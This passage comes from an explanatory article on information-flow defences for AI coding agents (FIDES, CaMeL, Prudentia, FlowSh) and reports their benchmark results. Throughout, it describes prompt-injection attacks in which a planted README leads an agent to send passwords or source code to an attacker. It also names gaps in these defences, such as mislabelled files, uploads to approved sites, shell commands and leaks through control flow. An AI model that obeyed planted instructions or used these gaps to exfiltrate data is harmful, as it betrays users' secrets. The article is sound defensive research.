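The harness checks these labels before each tool call. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy that lets an agent send data out if only trusted text has influenced the decision to send it, or if every recipient is an authorised reader. The first condition lets users share their own private data when they ask to.

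Suppose the developer labels her files and marks downloaded packages as untrusted. Her code host, the company that stores her repositories, may read her source code but not her passwords. The table shows how the label on the agent's context changes as the agent reads.

| What the agent reads | Label of that text | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's request | Trusted, anyone may read it | Trusted, anyone |
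| The shop's source code | Trusted, developer and code host | Trusted, developer and code host |
| The library's README | Untrusted, anyone | Untrusted, developer and code host |
| `.env.prod` | Trusted, developer only | Untrusted, developer only |

The agent now tries to send a web request to the "diagnostics" address. The context is untrusted and the server isn't an authorised reader, so the harness blocks the request. Rewording or encoding the passwords wouldn't help the attacker, because everything the model writes from this context gets the same label.

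The label also blocks legitimate work. Once the agent has opened `.env.prod`, it can no longer upload its fix to the code host, even if the fix contains no trace of the passwords. Nobody can tell precisely which parts of a context influenced a model's output, so FIDES assumes that all of them did. Costa and colleagues mention a looser method that estimates which messages mattered and generates the answer again from those alone, but they don't use it. TACIT avoids the problem for classified files by sealing their contents before the model sees them.

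### Reading untrusted text somewhere else

A harness can keep the main context's label from tightening by having a separate model read the untrusted text. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) works this way. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and passes untrusted text to a second, quarantined model, which extracts values such as a date or an address. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy allows or denies the call based on the values' tags. Planted text can make the quarantined model return a wrong value, but it can't add a step to the program.

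According to Kolluri and colleagues, CaMeL's plan can't depend on what tools return, which makes the design awkward for debugging. An agent told to "fix the failing test" can hardly make a plan before seeing the error.

FIDES lets the agent plan as it goes. When a tool returns text that would make the context's label stricter, the harness stores the text in a variable and shows the agent only the variable's name. The agent can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, ask a quarantined model about it, or open it and accept the stricter label. It can also limit the quarantined model's answer to yes or no. That answer carries at most one bit, too little to hold a planted instruction, so a policy may let the agent act on it. The agent could learn this way whether the library expects whole cents, but not how to run an unfamiliar set of tests.

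The quarantined reader can also be a disposable branch of the same conversation. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the program copies the conversation, clears the copy, has the model read the untrusted text there, and keeps only the answer. An address extracted this way from a stranger's email is still labelled untrusted.

That label matters because developers may trust a report that comes from their own system. Anthropic recommends using helper agents to isolate outside text, but warns that attackers gain a new route if the main agent trusts a helper's report more than the raw text. The report can also be wrong. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that tells the quarantined model to produce an empty summary.

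### Results on simulated tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on the AgentDojo benchmark. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 succeeded against FIDES, which hides data in variables but could still open a variable and follow the instructions in it. With policy checks, no injection succeeded against either agent. The table shows how many legitimate tasks each completed when there was no attack.

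| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, checks | FIDES, checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The checks provide the security, and the variables let the agent complete some tasks that the checks alone would block. A stronger model also helped, and FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1. Many of the banking failures were unavoidable under the policy, because the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted file. A coding agent that reads setup instructions has the same problem.

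The zero is weaker evidence about real use than it looks, because AgentDojo has no labels and the researchers marked a field as untrusted wherever the benchmark contained an attack on it. The result shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but a developer doesn't know in advance which file an attacker will choose.

In the comparison with TACIT, CaMeL completed 81% of AgentDojo's office tasks with o4-mini. Kolluri and colleagues report that such defences reduce task completion by up to 30% across the benchmark. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that, in one example plan with CaMeL-style tags, private notes stay secret whatever the quarantined model does. The proof fails if the attacker can see the contents of refused requests. Tags that follow data but ignore the program's choices also don't protect secrets in every plan. For example,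 an agent that fetches one of two public pages depending on a secret reveals something about the secret, even though neither address contains it. FIDES has this limitation too.

### Agents that know the rules

The agents in those tests didn't know the policies, so they often broke them needlessly. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that shows the agent the label on its context and the rules for each tool, and makes it justify opening a variable. On AgentDojo, Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer human interventions than FIDES and completed up to 9% more tasks without any.

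Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text once, instead of approving every action that follows from it. For an email with ten errands, that replaces ten prompts with one. But the user has to read the text carefully, because a developer who skimmed the library's README before endorsing it would turn the planted paragraph into a trusted instruction.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes labelling easier by giving fixed labels to tools, agents and databases. Its system, SEAgent, stopped every attack in its tests and completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. Labels this broad suit a tool that opens a front door, but they would be less useful for a tool that reads files in both `~/work/common` and `~/tax`.

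Other researchers have extended CaMeL to groups of agents (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026) and to agents that operate a computer through its screen (*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, 2026). The second paper found that task completion depended mostly on the quality of the planning model. It also found that AgentDojo's tasks are simple, with plans that average 4.9 tool calls, so success on them may be weak evidence that an agent can complete a long repair.

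### Tracking a shell command

Christodorescu and colleagues point out that CaMeL and FIDES assume each tool has a clear meaning. A "send email" tool does, but a shell command can do almost anything, including sending `.env.prod` elsewhere without the passwords ever entering the labelled context.

Kim and colleagues' FlowSh, published in November 2026, runs each command in a sandbox and tracks what it does. The command starts with the label of the agent's context. When any of its processes opens a file, a monitor in the Linux kernel reports it, and FlowSh adds that file's label. If the README leads the agent to run a script that reads `.env.prod` and contacts the "diagnostics" address, the script's label becomes "untrusted, developer only" as soon as the script opens the file. The proxy pauses the script, checks the label against the destination and returns an error without forwarding the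 request. The agent can then ask the developer to approve that destination for another attempt.

FlowSh also stores labels on the files themselves. If the agent copies the passwords into a test log, the log inherits their label, and so does any later session that opens the log. The restrictions therefore persist across sessions, whereas elastic least privilege drops them when a session ends. FlowSh holds back a command's file changes until it has checked them, so a policy can stop untrusted text from influencing the scripts that Git runs automatically.

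The researchers tested FlowSh on 17 office and software tasks, three times each, with GPT-6.2 Sol. For the attacks, they assumed the worst case, in which the attacker controls everything the model writes after it reads the planted text. The table compares FlowSh with an unrestricted shell, a sandbox with a list of common sites, and simpler tracking that treats all shell output as untrusted and secret.

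| | Completed, with approvals | Approvals per completed task | Completed, no approvals | Successful attacks, no approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted shell | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 100% |
| Sandbox with site list | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 7.7% |
| Simple tracking | 60.8% | 1.8 | 35.3% | 0% |
| FlowSh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 0% |

The security result is strong because it doesn't depend on the model resisting attacks. The list of approved sites also did well, failing only against one attack that altered an editor's settings file. But the attempted thefts all used the attacker's own server, so the test didn't include uploads to an approved site, the list's main weakness.

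The figures with approvals are optimistic because they assume a user who refuses every request an attacker has influenced and approves all the others. Real users are much less careful. Fewer prompts might help them pay attention, but Kim and colleagues haven't tested that.

FlowSh did worst on tasks that combined untrusted text with private data, as the payment repair does. Without approvals, it completed 6 of 27 such runs and all 24 of the others. With approvals, it completed 21 of the 27, at about 2.5 approvals each. As under the Rule of Two, a human still has to be involved, but the developer answers a few specific questions instead of supervising the whole session.

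FlowSh did better on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. It completed 67.8% of them with 0.4 approvals per completed task, while the unrestricted shell completed 77.5% with 9.7 approvals per completed task. But the task files were all labelled as trusted and public, so this result doesn't apply to a private repository. FlowSh also stops every process when a command ends, which would break a test that needs a server running in the background. It added between a third of a second and a second to each command, and tasks took 17% to 34% longer.

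### When everything becomes secret

FlowSh treats opening a file as reading all of it. If the payment agent used `grep` to search the whole shop folder for the rounding function, the search would open `.env.prod`, and its results would carry the passwords' label even if they contained only source code. If the agent then corrected the function in `common`, the edited file would also become "developer only", and so would the context of any later session that read it.

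Researchers call this label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of agents working on more than 9,000 invented tasks and measured the share of tool calls that involved a secret label. Labels spread less when agents could communicate directly. With 4 sensitive tools out of 20, routing every message through one coordinator raised the share by about 5 percentage points. Using more agents also reduced the spread, but it created more connections to monitor. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents helped too. Some labels still spread even in the ideal arrangement. The simulation used no language models, so it doesn't show how much work real agents would lose.

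The remaining remedy is declassification, a decision that something derived from secret data is safe to release. In the auditor example from the discussion of user approval, the totals come from private invoice rows. If the invoices count as untrusted, the harness would block the report the user asked for until someone declassified it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that agents may become unusable without safe automatic rules for declassification. Kolluri and colleagues left declassification out of Prudentia because the right decision depends so much on the situation. They have people approve individual actions instead, which brings back the permission prompt.

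### Someone has to label the files

In all these tests, researchers who understood the tasks assigned the labels. The developer would have to assign them herself, which is much the same job as listing her sensitive folders for a sandbox.

The default for unlabelled files can limit the harm when she forgets to label one. One of FlowSh's example settings treats these files as untrusted and readable only by the user. If she forgets to label `~/tax`, the agent can read it but can't send it out without her approval. But if she labels nothing, almost every network request will need her approval once the agent has opened a file.

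Wrong labels are worse than missing ones. In Kim and colleagues' test configuration, data from package registries counts as trusted, which makes installing software easier. If the payment agent had installed the library under that setting, the planted README would have counted as trusted too. If the developer had also labelled `.env.prod` as trusted because she wrote it, the context would still have been trusted when the agent tried to send the passwords, and the policy lets a trusted context send private data anywhere.

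### Leaks that only one approach stops

Read limits can't protect data the agent has to read, but flow rules can. Read limits can still stop leaks that flow rules would treat as authorised. In Anthropic's internal test, an employee pasted in instructions to send away Amazon credentials. Those instructions would count as trusted because they came from the user. The table assumes correct labels and the policy described above.

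| Leak | Labels and flow rules | Limits on reading |
|---|---|---|
| The README has the agent send the shop's source code to a stranger | Blocked | Not blocked, because the repair needs the code |
| The user pastes in instructions that send her credentials away | Allowed | Blocked if the credentials are out of reach |
| The agent uploads private code to an attacker's account at the developer's code host | Allowed if the label covers the whole site | Not blocked |
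| The company that runs the model receives the tax records | Allowed, because FIDES doesn't check queries to the model | Blocked if the folder is out of reach |

Read limits also make labels more practical. If the developer hides `.env.prod`, `~/.ssh` and `~/tax`, which the repair doesn't need, a search can't open them and add their labels to the agent's context. Her code host is then still allowed to read the context, so the agent can upload the finished repair even after reading the README. It can't send the source code to the "diagnostics" server.
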